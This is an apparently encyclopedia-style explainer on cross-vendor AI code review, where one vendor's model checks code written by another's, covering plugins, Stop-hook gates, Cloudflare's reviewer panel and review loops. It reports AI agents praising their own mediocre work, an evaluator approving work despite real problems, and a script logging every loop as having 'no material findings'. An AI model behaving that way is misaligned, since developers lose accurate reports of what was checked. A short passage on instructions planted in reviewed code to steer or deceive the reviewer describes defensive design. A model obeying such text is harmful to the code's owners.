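# Cross-vendor code review in agentic AI

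## What is cross-vendor code review?

In cross-vendor code review, an AI model from one company checks code written by another company's model before a developer accepts it. A vendor is the company that trains a model, such as Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for the GPT models or Google for Gemini. Programming teams have long asked a second programmer to read each change before it joins the shared codebase, and once AI models began to write whole changes, some developers had a model do the second reading too. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that the two arrangements they see most often in practice are Claude writing and OpenAI's model reviewing, and the reverse.

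### One change, from request to merge

UT Austin's teaching slides, *Models should verify each other*, follow a small repair through a cross-vendor code review. The program serves several customers, or tenants, from one installation and caches recent results to avoid computing them twice. Each result is stored under a label, called a key, that contains the user's number but not the customer's. User 7 at one company therefore shares an entry with user 7 at another, and one of them can receive the other's data. The developer types a request to fix the cache key because cache entries leak between tenants.

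The request goes to a coding agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files, edits code and runs commands until it reports that the task is done. In the slides, the agent edits one file, adds a test, runs the test suite and concludes that the fix is correct. The second model will find that this conclusion is premature.

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, passes in files and instructions, and carries out its commands. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness and Codex CLI is OpenAI's. A faulty harness can ruin a review however good the model is. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested their own review software with a simulated reviewer that always returned a clean verdict. They cut the material off at four points, from one percent delivered to all but one character.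 An earlier version of the software had counted all four as completed reviews.

Next, a script collects the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes, and gives it to the other vendor's model with instructions on what to inspect. That model may read the rest of the project but not alter it. On GitHub, a site where teams keep shared code, the diff is usually part of a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before anyone merges it. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, OpenAI's own reviewer reads the pull request's diff, follows any written project guidance, and posts an ordinary review focused on serious issues.

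In the slides, the reviewer returns three findings. The first, a blocker with line numbers, is that the same user number under two tenants still produces one cache entry, so the key must include the tenant. The second asks for a test with two tenants and one user number, and the third asks for a clearer note in the documentation. The writing agent must answer each finding exactly once. It corrects the key, promises the note, and contests the request for a test by citing one that creates user 7 under tenants A and B and fails with the old key. The reviewer checks that reason in the next round. If a blocker is still unresolved after the permitted number of rounds, the disagreement goes to the developer, who always makes the final decision to merge.

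A reviewer that only reads code, as this one does, performs a static review. The quickest static review reads only the diff, but Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who worked on OpenAI's reviewer, report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that this often misses how a change interacts with the rest of the codebase. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when they gave it the whole repository and let it run code.

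Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. Recall is the share of the real bugs that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs. If a change contains four bugs and the reviewer files five reports, three of which each identify a different bug, recall is 3/4 and precision 3/5. A reviewer can raise its recall by reporting every doubtful line, and the developer then pays in false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues write the trade down as an expected value. With P for the probability that a finding is correct, S for the cost it saves, V for the cost of having a person check it and F for the damage that a false alarm does, a finding is worth showing when

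The condition P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0 is equivalent to P > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose a bug would take up ten hours of work later, a check takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. The reviewer should then report anything it considers more than about 10% likely to be a bug. A typo that would take up only six minutes isn't worth reporting, even when the reviewer is certain of it. OpenAI's team accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision because developers bypass a noisy tool. A team that maintains a payment system might well choose differently. Recall is also harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of all the bugs. The test that Trębacz and colleagues ran covered only issues that people had already identified.

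Review can also cause a regression, which means it turns working code into failing code. On one of the programming-contest problems that Xiang and colleagues used, Claude's draft passed the hidden tests, but GPT-5.5, as reviewer, replaced the solution's central sorted list with a different data structure, and the new version failed. On another problem, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's faulty method with one that passed. The reviewer in that experiment had to return a complete program every time. In the UT Austin arrangement, the reviewer can only report, so a regression occurs only if the writer acts on a bad report.

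Pass-or-fail tests do not capture every effect of a review. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a case where a reviewing tool found that a program never recorded that its set-up had finished, so every call repeated the set-up. The repair fixed a real fault but did not change the benchmark score.

### Session, product, model and vendor

A second reviewer usually differs from the first in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why it found something the first missed. At the software company mabl, Claude reviewed code by default and developers could also call on Codex, which kept finding blocking issues that Claude had missed. In mabl's *When the Codex review catches blocking issues the Claude review missed* (2026), the author asks whether Codex is the better reviewer or whether any second look at the same diff would have done as much, and admits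 to not knowing. Answering that question requires separating four differences that the phrase "another AI checked it" combines.

A session is one conversation with a model, including all the text that has gone into it. When an agent checks its change in the same session where it wrote it, its earlier explanation is still in the conversation and anchors the second check, according to the UT Austin slides. A new session of the same model avoids this if it is given the diff without the conversation. This is usually called fresh-context review. Switching vendors doesn't remove the anchor if the second model is given the first one's explanation, as when a developer pastes Codex's full transcript into Claude and asks whether it agrees.

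A product is what the developer installs or subscribes to, and it may run another company's model. Xiang and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's Claude Code. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a rival coding agent, also offers Claude models, and an unofficial bridge, CCodex's *Claude Code'x*, runs them inside OpenAI's Codex app. A developer who writes a feature with Claude in Claude Code and has it reviewed by Claude in Copilot CLI has therefore used two companies' products but only one vendor's models. A single product can also combine models from two vendors. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that a Copilot CLI session running on Claude can call on a GPT model as critic.

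Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 45,269 pull requests that one AI product wrote and another reviewed. Only 117 of them paired products from the same company, such as Google's Jules and Gemini Code Assist. The rest are not necessarily cross-vendor in the sense used here, because public records rarely show which model a product was running. For example, Copilot was the most frequent reviewer in these pairs, but its name on a review does not show which company's model was used.

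A review can be cross-model without being cross-vendor, since one vendor can train several models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares three reviewers: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If Flash reviewed code that Pro had written, both models would come from Google and might share much of their training.

| Arrangement | Fresh session? | Different product? | Different model? | Different vendor? |
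|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex checks its change in the same conversation | No | No | No | No |
| A new Codex session, same model, reads the diff | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads code by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in one tool | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude in Copilot CLI reads code by the same Claude model in Claude Code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude in Claude Code reads the full transcript of a Codex session | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
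| Claude in Claude Code reads only the diff from a Codex session | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers usually use "cross-vendor code review" to mean the arrangement in the last row. All four differences are present there, so any of them could explain why the reviewer found a bug, or the reviewer could simply be the stronger model. To attribute the find to the change of vendor, one would have to give the same diff to a fresh session of the model that wrote the code and compare the results.

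### What human review is for

People review each other's code for several reasons besides catching bugs. *The End of Code Review* (2026) takes four goals from the software researchers Bacchelli and Bird: detecting defects, enforcing style and standards, transferring knowledge, and keeping the team aware of what is changing. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) adds shared ownership, feedback on design and informal mentoring. In review, a second engineer also decides whether to ship the change, edit it or reject it, and the team can later ask that person why.

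A model can take over much of the first two, since it reads every diff without tiring and can apply a team's written rules. *The End of Code Review* goes further and argues that human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance, because a person reading a diff is badly placed to catch the errors such code may contain, while the growing review queue delays everyone. The argument has some force with respect to defects and speed.

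A colleague who reviews a change also comes to understand it. When a model does the review instead, the developer may learn something from the findings, but no colleague has had to work out what the code does. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' writing, proposes that automated review undermines both collective ownership and knowledge transfer. It also proposes that AI which assists a human reviewer improves that reviewer's skills, so the loss seems to come from removing the person rather than from adding the model. Both propositions are based on opinions rather than measured effects, though the mechanism is plausible.

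Accountability does not transfer to a model, because a model cannot be held responsible for a failure. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) therefore proposes a process in which the model suggests changes, the human author makes them, and a "Review Responsible" person decides whether the model's review is enough or the change is critical or complex enough to need a human reader. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams using their own tool may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

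### The assumption behind the second vendor

Developers mainly hand over the search for defects, and they use a second vendor because they expect its model to search better than one from the vendor whose model wrote the code. When GitHub announced its GPT critic for Claude sessions, it said that a model reviewing its own work brings "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". In its documentation, GitHub makes the milder claim that a different model is *less likely* to share them. skills.sh's *codex-review*, an instruction file developers use to set up a Codex review of Claude's code, refers to "fundamentally different blind spots" but sensibly adds that another vendor's model will not catch facts that are out of date in both models' training, or a misreading of the developer's wishes that reaches the reviewer through the writing model's brief.

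In another example from GitHub, GPT-5.4, acting as the critic, caught a bug that a Claude session had missed in the code of OpenLibrary, a book catalogue. A loop overwrote the same entry on every pass, so three of the four filter categories silently dropped out of every search. GitHub does not report whether a fresh Claude session would also have caught the bug. Cross-vendor review assumes that a model from another vendor will often catch mistakes that the writer missed and that a second session of the writer's own model would miss again.

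## How does a pipeline with two vendors' models work?

The two models in a cross-vendor pipeline exchange information only through the software that connects them. That software determines when a review happens, what the reviewing model receives and whether anyone has to act on the result, so two pipelines with the same pair of models can behave very differently. Four kinds of pipeline are common.

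| Form | Who starts the review | What the reviewer receives | What it may do | What it returns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command in the writer's session (OpenAI's Codex plugin for Claude Code) | The developer | The changes, with the project's files at hand | Read | Findings | The developer |
| Checkpoint (GitHub's Rubber Duck) | Usually the writing agent | A plan, code or tests, with the project's files at hand | Read and search | Findings with suggested fixes | The writing agent |
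| Pull-request bot (Codex on GitHub) | A new pull request, or a developer's request | The diff and the project's written guidance | Read and comment | Review comments | Whoever may merge |
| Panel under a coordinator (Cloudflare) | A new or updated pull request | The filtered diff, the description and earlier comments, with the project's files at hand | Read and search | One combined review with a verdict | The coordinator, unless a person overrides it |

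### A command in the writer's session

On 30 March 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that runs its reviewer, Codex, inside a competitor's harness, Claude Code. After two weeks the plugin had 55 merged pull requests, according to Vaughan's *codex-plugin-cc* (2026). OpenAI's instructions as of early April, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *openai/codex-plugin-cc* (2026), describe two kinds of review.

A developer working with Claude starts an ordinary review by typing `/codex:review`. Codex then reviews either the developer's uncommitted changes or the differences between the current branch and another. It works in the developer's own copy of the project, so it can follow a changed function into files that the diff does not show. It returns its findings without changing anything, and the developer decides whether Claude should act on them.

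The command `/codex:adversarial-review` runs an adversarial review, which questions the design as well as the details. For the leaking cache, an ordinary review would look for mistakes in the key, while an adversarial one might question whether the program should cache customers' data that way at all. The developer can add instructions to the adversarial command, such as a request to look for race conditions (bugs that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order). The ordinary command doesn't accept instructions, so there is no obvious way for Claude's own account of the change to enter the review. Pasting that account into the adversarial command's instructions would reintroduce the anchor.

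In *OpenAI Just Shipped a Plugin So Codex Runs Inside Claude Code*, oldeucryptoboi traced a request through the plugin's code. When a developer types the command, Claude Code starts a small script that passes the request to a Codex program on the same computer, waits for the answer, and prints it. The plugin uses the developer's existing Codex login and settings. Those settings also determine which model does the reviewing, so if a project's settings name the small GPT-5.4-mini, that model reviews the code.

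With `/codex:rescue`, the plugin can also have Codex investigate a bug and possibly try to fix it. If Codex writes a fix, a cross-vendor review has to come from Claude or a third vendor's model. The messaging company Sendbird publishes a plugin for this reverse pairing, in which Claude reviews code inside Codex. Its commands follow the same division, and a plain request for a code review gets an ordinary review, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github sendbird/cc-plugin-codex v1.0.8*.

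A developer can get much the same result without a vendor's plugin. *Second Opinion*, from the computer security firm Trail of Bits, is a skill, which is a set of written instructions that a coding agent loads when needed. Claude Code follows them to capture a diff and send it to Codex, Google's Antigravity or both. When both review, they receive the same diff, so any difference in their findings comes from the reviewers. Claude must then list each finding with its source model, severity, location in the code, impact and a suggested correction, and must keep any assessment of its own separate. This separation is sensible because the model that relays the criticism is often the one whose code is under review.

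### Holding up the writer's turn

The developer has to remember to type all of these commands, so the Codex plugin has an optional review gate, which Vaughan describes as experimental. The gate relies on a hook, which Anthropic defines as a script that runs before Claude acts and can allow the action, ask about it or block it. When the gate is on, a Stop hook runs as Claude is about to end its turn and has Codex run a review based on Claude's response. If Codex finds issues, the hook prevents Claude from ending its turn until it has addressed them.

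OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many vendors' models, has a tutorial on building a similar gate from scratch. Its hook checks for uncommitted changes. If there are none, the hook exits silently and Claude finishes. Otherwise it returns a structured message with the decision "block" and a reason, which summarizes the changed files and gives instructions for the review. The hook has a ten-second time limit, too short for most reviews, so the review happens afterwards and depends on Claude following the instructions. In OpenAI's version, the hook runs the review itself, which is slower but harder to skip.

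With a gate, neither the developer nor the writer decides whether to review, and the session has no natural end. OpenAI warns that Claude and Codex can get into a long loop that quickly uses up the developer's allowance on both services, and it recommends the gate only to people who plan to watch the session.

### Checkpoints before the code is finished

By the time a diff exists, several hundred lines of code may already depend on a bad decision, so GitHub's critic for Copilot CLI, Rubber Duck, can intervene earlier. GitHub's launch announcement lists three checkpoints for complex work: after the agent drafts a plan, after it completes a complex implementation, and after it writes tests but before it runs them. GitHub expects the largest gains from reviewing the plan. In one of its examples, the critic found that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs,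 and that one of the scheduled tasks was an infinite loop.

The timing of the third checkpoint matters because an agent that has misunderstood the task can write a test that encodes the same misunderstanding, see it pass and become more confident in the wrong code. A critic that reads the test before it is run can question what the test checks.

The main agent normally decides when to call Rubber Duck, using the same tool it uses to start other subagents (separate agents that each do one job and report back). It gives Rubber Duck its plan, code or tests, and the critic can search the rest of the project for context. In another of GitHub's examples, from the forum software NodeBB, new code had stopped writing a database entry that three files still read. Access to the rest of the project helped the critic catch this conflict, which someone reading only the changed lines could easily miss.

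Copilot can also call the critic when it keeps failing at something, and the developer can request a critique at any time. According to GitHub's documentation, the critic sorts its findings into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and gives the impact and a specific fix for each. The main agent then decides what to do with the findings and summarizes the critique for the developer. A developer who relies on the summary therefore gets the objections in the words of the model whose work was criticized. Trail of Bits' rule guards against this risk.

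GitHub launched Rubber Duck as an experiment in which GPT-5.4 criticized Claude's work. On 7 May 2026, GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for sessions that run on a GPT model and upgraded the critic for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. GitHub (2026) made Rubber Duck generally available in Copilot CLI on 2 June. It works only in sessions that run on Claude or GPT models. The August release of the code editor Visual Studio Code (2026) added Rubber Duck as an experimental command.

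Developers can check that the critique came from another vendor's model because Copilot CLI's timeline shows which model acted as critic, for example claude-opus-4.7, according to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.44-0*. The check is useful because only one of Copilot CLI's two review features, Rubber Duck, uses the other vendor's model. The ordinary code review agent has used the same model as the session since late May, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.56* (2026).

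### Bots on pull requests

A review bot starts when someone opens a pull request or requests a review on one. It doesn't need access to the session in which the code was written, which may have ended days earlier on another person's computer. Some bots can search the repository or run the code. The whole team can see the bot's comments. A developer then answers them and updates the pull request, or tells the writing agent to do so.

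This arrangement gives the reviewer a fresh context by default, but it doesn't guarantee a reviewer from a second vendor, because a bot usually reviews changes regardless of which model wrote them. OpenAI's bot, for example, provides cross-vendor review for changes Claude wrote but not for those Codex wrote. A team that wants cross-vendor review every time has to record which model wrote each change and choose a reviewer from another vendor.

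The simplest review bot pastes the diff into a prompt and asks a model to find bugs. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, tried this on its own code. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), by Cloudflare engineer Ryan Skidmore, reports that the bot produced many vague suggestions, flagged nonexistent syntax errors and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare then built a much more elaborate system.

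### Several reviewers under a coordinator

When a Cloudflare engineer opens a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request), a script first measures the change. A change of at most ten lines normally gets a coordinator and one general reviewer. Larger changes get more reviewers, and any change that exceeds a hundred lines or touches a file whose path suggests it is security-related gets the full panel of up to seven specialists. These specialists cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, compliance with the company's engineering rules, and the instruction files that coding agents read.

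Next, the software removes files classified as noise, such as dependency lists and files marked as generated by a tool. It keeps database migrations even if they have this marker, because they can change how a database stores its data. The filter saves money, but any other file with the marker goes unreviewed, no matter who wrote it.

The specialists then work at the same time, each in its own session. They read the parts of the diff that concern them and can search the source code. Their prompts list what to ignore. For example, the security reviewer must not report risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Skidmore considers these prohibitions the most valuable part of the prompts, because without them developers get so many speculative warnings that they learn to ignore them all.

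Each specialist labels its findings as critical, warning or suggestion. The coordinator merges duplicates and drops findings that it judges speculative or false, reading the source code itself when it is unsure. It then applies a fixed rule, approving a change that has only suggestions or a single warning in otherwise clean code. If several warnings point to a pattern of risk, the bot withdraws any earlier approval, and a critical finding blocks the merge. A person can force approval by commenting "break glass", which engineers did on 288 merge requests in the first month, or 0.6% of the total.

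Cloudflare uses models from three vendors, but it assigns them by the difficulty of the job:

| Role | Models |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
| Code quality, security and performance | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex |
| Documentation, releases and agent instructions | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 |

The system assigns models to these roles regardless of who wrote the code. If Claude wrote a change, Claude Sonnet may inspect it and Claude Opus may make the final judgment. When a Claude model is overloaded, the system switches to an older Claude model, so the fallback rules don't add variety either. Even a panel with reviewers from several vendors would pass all its findings through one coordinator, which can discard any of them. If models from the same vendor share blind spots, the coordinator's vendor could matter more than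 any specialist's.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. The reviewers produced about 1.2 findings per review, a number Cloudflare says it kept low on purpose. Cloudflare does not report how many findings were correct or how many bugs the reviewers missed. It states that its security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but by its own counts the code quality reviewer rated 6,460 of 74,898 findings critical, which is nearly 9%.

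### The loop and its stopping rule

A review only improves the code if someone acts on it, and the repair may need a review of its own. Many pipelines therefore run in a loop. anywhere-agents' *implement-review*, for example, has Claude prepare the diff and Codex review it, and repeats this until the findings are resolved. A cautious version of such a loop looks like this:

```
max_rounds = 3
replies = none

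for round = 1 to max_rounds:
    diff = all changes since the task began
    review = reviewer(original request, diff, replies)

    if review is missing, cut off or unreadable:
        stop as "not reviewed"; the developer takes over
    if review contains no open blockers:
        stop as "reviewed"; the developer decides on the merge
    if round = max_rounds:
        stop as "disputed"; the developer settles the open blockers

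    replies = writer fixes or contests each finding
    run the tests
```

In the leaking-cache example, the reviewer finds no open blocker in the second round, so the loop stops as "reviewed". Three rounds allow at most three reviews and two repairs. Every repair gets a review, because the loop can end only after a review.

The pipeline first checks for an unreadable review, because an empty report looks much like a clean one. Trail of Bits tells Claude to treat a crash, missing output or a refused permission as incomplete work, and forbids it to shorten an oversized diff without saying so. Cloudflare's software retries when a model reaches its output limit mid-report, and ends any review session that produces nothing for 60 seconds. These measures guard against the fault that Xu and Chen found in their earlier software.

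When the models disagree, the outcome depends on which one the design favours. In Copilot CLI, the main agent can reject the critic's advice, so it may dismiss a correct warning and leave a bug in place. With the Codex gate, the reviewer can keep the writer from finishing. The writer may then give in to a false alarm, since changing the code is the quickest way past the gate, and the change may cause a regression. Evidence that both models can check, such as the test that the writer cites in the UT Austin slides, is a better way to settle a disagreement than favouring either model by default.

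Some disagreements can't be settled by such a test, as when the models differ over whether a design is too complicated. A person has to decide these, and Cloudflare's system has rules for handling the person's reply. If a developer replies "won't fix", the coordinator treats the finding as closed. If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the reasons and either closes the finding or argues back. Two reviewers may also differ because one noticed something the other missed. Trail of Bits asks for a summary of where the reviewers agree and differ, and warns against treating agreement as proof.

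A review loop that ends only when the reviewer has nothing left to report may also never end, because the reviewer is prompted to find problems, its answers vary between runs, and every repair adds new lines to criticize. It helps to count only blockers and to show the reviewer its previous comments. Cloudflare's coordinator receives its previous review with the status of each finding, and it must repeat unfixed findings and omit those the developer has fixed. Another review starts only when a developer submits new code, so the system cannot keep running by itself. The average merge request went through 2.7 reviews.

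Only a limit on the number of rounds guarantees that the loop ends. The strictest limit is one round, which is easy to set in Claude Code because the harness marks Claude's next attempt to finish after a block as a repeat, and the Stop hook can let it through. fbakkensen (2026) uses this rule in a quality gate that requires one review and then lets the agent finish, but nobody checks the repairs made after the review. inematds, in *Prompt 03 — Stop-hook lifecycle*, plans a similar single pass, in which Codex writes a review and a file of proposed fixes before the loop moves to "done". One early script in that project records every finished loop as having "no material findings", whatever Codex found. The plan is to change this later, but until then a developer who trusts the record could mistake an ignored warning for an approval.

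### How to keep the reviewer from changing the code

All four forms in the first table let the reviewer read the code but not edit it. If the reviewer could edit, no one would review its changes, and it might alter a file while the first agent was still working on it.

Developers use different methods to keep the reviewing model from changing code. Socket's *@github/copilot* shows that Copilot CLI's April 2026 definition of Rubber Duck gave the critic access to every tool and told it in the prompt not to change the code directly. GitHub's later documentation states that the critic cannot edit files. According to NewReleases' *github sendbird/cc-plugin-codex v1.2.0*, Sendbird's plugin removes the tool Claude uses to run commands and blocks Claude from writing files outside a temporary folder. An instruction alone is weaker protection than limits like these, because a model can misread it or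 fail to follow it.

Withholding the command line gives stronger protection, but the reviewer then cannot run the tests, so it loses part of the advantage that Trębacz and colleagues measured. A team can keep the protection and still let the reviewer run tests by giving it a disposable copy of the project, though this takes more work to set up.

Restricting the reviewer to reporting also limits the damage if the material under review contains instructions that fool it. Cloudflare removes the markers that someone would need to imitate its prompt's structure in a merge request description and slip in orders to the coordinator. Trail of Bits has Claude keep the developer's requirements separate from text from the repository. Neither measure stops a persuasive comment in the code from influencing the reviewer. Sendbird's plugin, however, leaves the network open so that Claude can consult web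 pages, and a deceived reviewer could in principle send parts of the code elsewhere.

### How much of the writer's reasoning to pass on

The argument for withholding the writer's explanation from the reviewer is based on the anchoring effect from the UT Austin slides. For example, a reviewer who first reads the writer's conclusion that the user number identifies each customer's data may accept it and look for errors only in the rest of the code.

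A reviewer that isn't given the writer's reasons may report a deliberate choice as a mistake, or recommend an approach that the writer has already tried and abandoned. It also needs the developer's request, since code can run without errors and still do something the developer didn't ask for. A reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer the request verbatim, the project's rules and the diff, but not the rest of the conversation. The writer can then give its reasons if it contests a finding, after the reviewer has made its own assessment.

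Rubber Duck largely takes the opposite approach. It is named after programmers' habit of explaining a problem aloud to a toy duck to help them notice the mistake. GitHub describes Copilot as setting out its current thinking for the critic to examine. At the planning stage there is little alternative, because no code exists yet. After the implementation, the critic could start from the code instead. If it starts from the writer's account, it loses some of the independence that GitHub wanted from another vendor's model.

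The same trade-off appears between rounds. A reviewer that sees its earlier findings can check whether the writer fixed them, but it may also keep looking at the same parts of the code. A team that can run one more review could do the last round in a fresh session that gets only the request and the final diff.

### Findings or a rewrite

The last choice is what the reviewer returns. If it returns findings, the writer has to interpret each one, then find and fix the fault, which takes at least one more model call. But the writer can dispute a false alarm before it affects the code, and the developer can see the reviewer's objections. Software can also act on findings. Trail of Bits has Codex grade each one from 0 to 3 in a fixed format, and Cloudflare's bot approves or blocks code based on the severity of the findings.

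A rewrite is quicker, since the reviewer returns a corrected program and the pipeline can end there. It suits cases where the reviewer is clearly the better programmer, or where the fault is too deep for a list of small corrections to help. However, a rewrite can mix unnecessary changes with real corrections, and so cause regressions like the one that Xiang and colleagues recorded. The pipeline can catch some of these by running the same tests on both versions and keeping the original when only the rewrite fails, provided the tests cover the changed behaviour.

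Many reviewers return a finding with a suggested correction, as Rubber Duck and Trail of Bits' skill do. The writer model is still responsible for applying the correction. It may copy a bad suggestion without checking it, so the pipeline should test and review the new version just as it did the first.

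## Why did developers adopt it, and how common is it?

Reviewing a change with a second vendor's model costs money, takes time and produces another list of findings. Of the reasons developers give for accepting this, only the belief that models from different vendors make different mistakes favours using a second vendor. The volume of AI-written code is a reason to automate review, but any capable model could do that. Agents' tendency to approve their own work is a reason to use a separate reviewer, which can be a second session of the same model. The vendors' commercial interests and simple ways to connect tools made a second vendor easy to try.

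### More code than people can read

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws on articles and Reddit threads by practitioners. Most of them start from the premise that agents multiply the code each developer can produce, while the capacity to review it grows only when the team hires. OpenAI's Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release, according to research cited there. Practitioners say that as the queue grows, reviewers either read each change less carefully or spend more of the day reviewing and less writing code, which many find draining. One contributor argues that a team in this position must either add an automated first pass or accept that human review has become just for show. The sample over-represents vocal early adopters, and some of the writing comes from companies with a product to sell.

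*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the pressure inside an unnamed company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company paid for unlimited use of Claude Code and of Cursor, an AI code editor. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

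At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. When the researchers compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they could link an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the doubling followed company-wide trends.

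Company-wide, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level because more people were also contributing. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

Automated reviewers did most of the extra reviewing. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The median human reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Late in the period, the company began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes. Human review still caused delays. After the June 2025 announcement, adjusting for month and size, AI-authored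 pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests.

This is good evidence that AI can overload a company's reviewers, though it comes from a single company that was unusually keen on AI and had no budget limit. He and his colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. They do not report which vendors' models did the automated reviewing. Most of the company's AI-written code came from Claude Code by the end, so the automated reviewers may have included Claude. Overloaded reviewers give a company a reason to automate code review, but these figures do not show which vendor's model it should use.

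Review is not always the main bottleneck. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold and that source control, the system that stores code and combines changes to it, became its biggest development bottleneck.

### Agents that approve their own work

Developers with too much code to review may not be able to rely on the writing agent to check itself, because agents tend to overrate their own work. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes this problem. Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, was trying to get Claude to build complete applications over several hours without human help. When he had agents assess what they had produced, they praised it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good, but agents also showed poor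 judgement on tasks with verifiable results.

He therefore divided the work among three agents. A planner turned a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. The generator and evaluator agreed in advance on what would count as finished. If the application fell below the evaluator's threshold on any criterion, the generator had to try again.

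Separating the evaluator from the generator was not enough to make the evaluator strict. According to Anthropic, in early runs it found real problems, concluded that they were unimportant and approved the work anyway. It also tended to test only the obvious paths through a program. Rajasekaran read its logs to find where its judgement differed from his, then rewrote its instructions. This took several rounds, but he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator criticise its own work.

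In one comparison, Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced an editor that looked plausible, but the game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a game he could play, at more than twenty times the cost. Some of the improvement may have come from the planner, which had expanded his one sentence into a specification with sixteen features. He later moved to a newer Claude model and found that the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably, though it still helped with the hardest parts of a build.

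Claude played all three roles, so the account supports using a separate reviewer with its own instructions, which a team can do without a second vendor. Rajasekaran also suspects that the evaluator remained lenient because language models tend to be generous towards text written by language models. If he is right, a reviewer from OpenAI might be generous to Claude's code too.

Public code reviews give little sign that AI products review their own code more leniently. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted the comments that four products left on GitHub pull requests. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own changes than on other products'. Codex commented about equally on both. A minority of heavily discussed pull requests produced most of the gap, and the two groups of changes may differ in size, programming language and many other ways. A review with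 many comments can also be lenient if it leaves out a serious bug. The numbers are too rough to refute Rajasekaran's experience, but they don't add to the case for a second vendor.

### A bug that survived a week

*Why Not Both?*, a February 2026 post by Tramel, a research scientist at NVIDIA, argues specifically for a reviewer from another vendor. Tramel used Claude Code as his main tool, and over about a week Claude Opus 4.6 had built him a program that searches his notes. The program kept an index of the files in a folder and updated it whenever a file changed. But if someone moved a file out of the folder, the program processed the new location and never deleted the old entry, so searches returned notes that no longer existed.

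Tramel connected Codex to Claude Code and asked Claude to have it review the file from several angles. Claude started three Codex sessions at once, one to look for errors, one for slow code and one for awkward design. In under a minute they found eighteen issues, including the file-move bug. Claude turned the issues into a list of repairs and had a new Codex session make them. The whole process took about ten minutes and two prompts from Tramel.

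Like GitHub, Tramel attributes the result to blind spots shared by models from the same family. He argues that a model from another family therefore provides more new information per review, and cites the file-move bug as an example. GitHub later added its critic from another vendor even though Copilot could already reflect on its own output, as Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* points out.

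Tramel's bug is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because he had spent the week building the program with Claude and does not describe asking a fresh Claude session for a dedicated review. He specifically asked Codex to look for failures that silently lose data or give incorrect results, and the file-move bug is one of those. Three new Claude sessions with the same three prompts might have found it too. His experience does show that a review from outside the original work was worth ten minutes, and a developer who has just watched it succeed has little reason to try the same review with the original vendor's model. Stories like this can spread a practice well before anyone has tested the explanation, which would take experiments with known bugs.

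### Fewer false alarms

Some developers want a second vendor more to weed out false bug reports than to find more bugs. Lawson, in *Using AI to write better code more slowly*, wrote in May 2026 that current models find more bugs than he can deal with, and that the hard part is deciding which reports are true and which bugs are worth fixing. He took from another article the idea that having more different models review a change makes invented bugs less likely.

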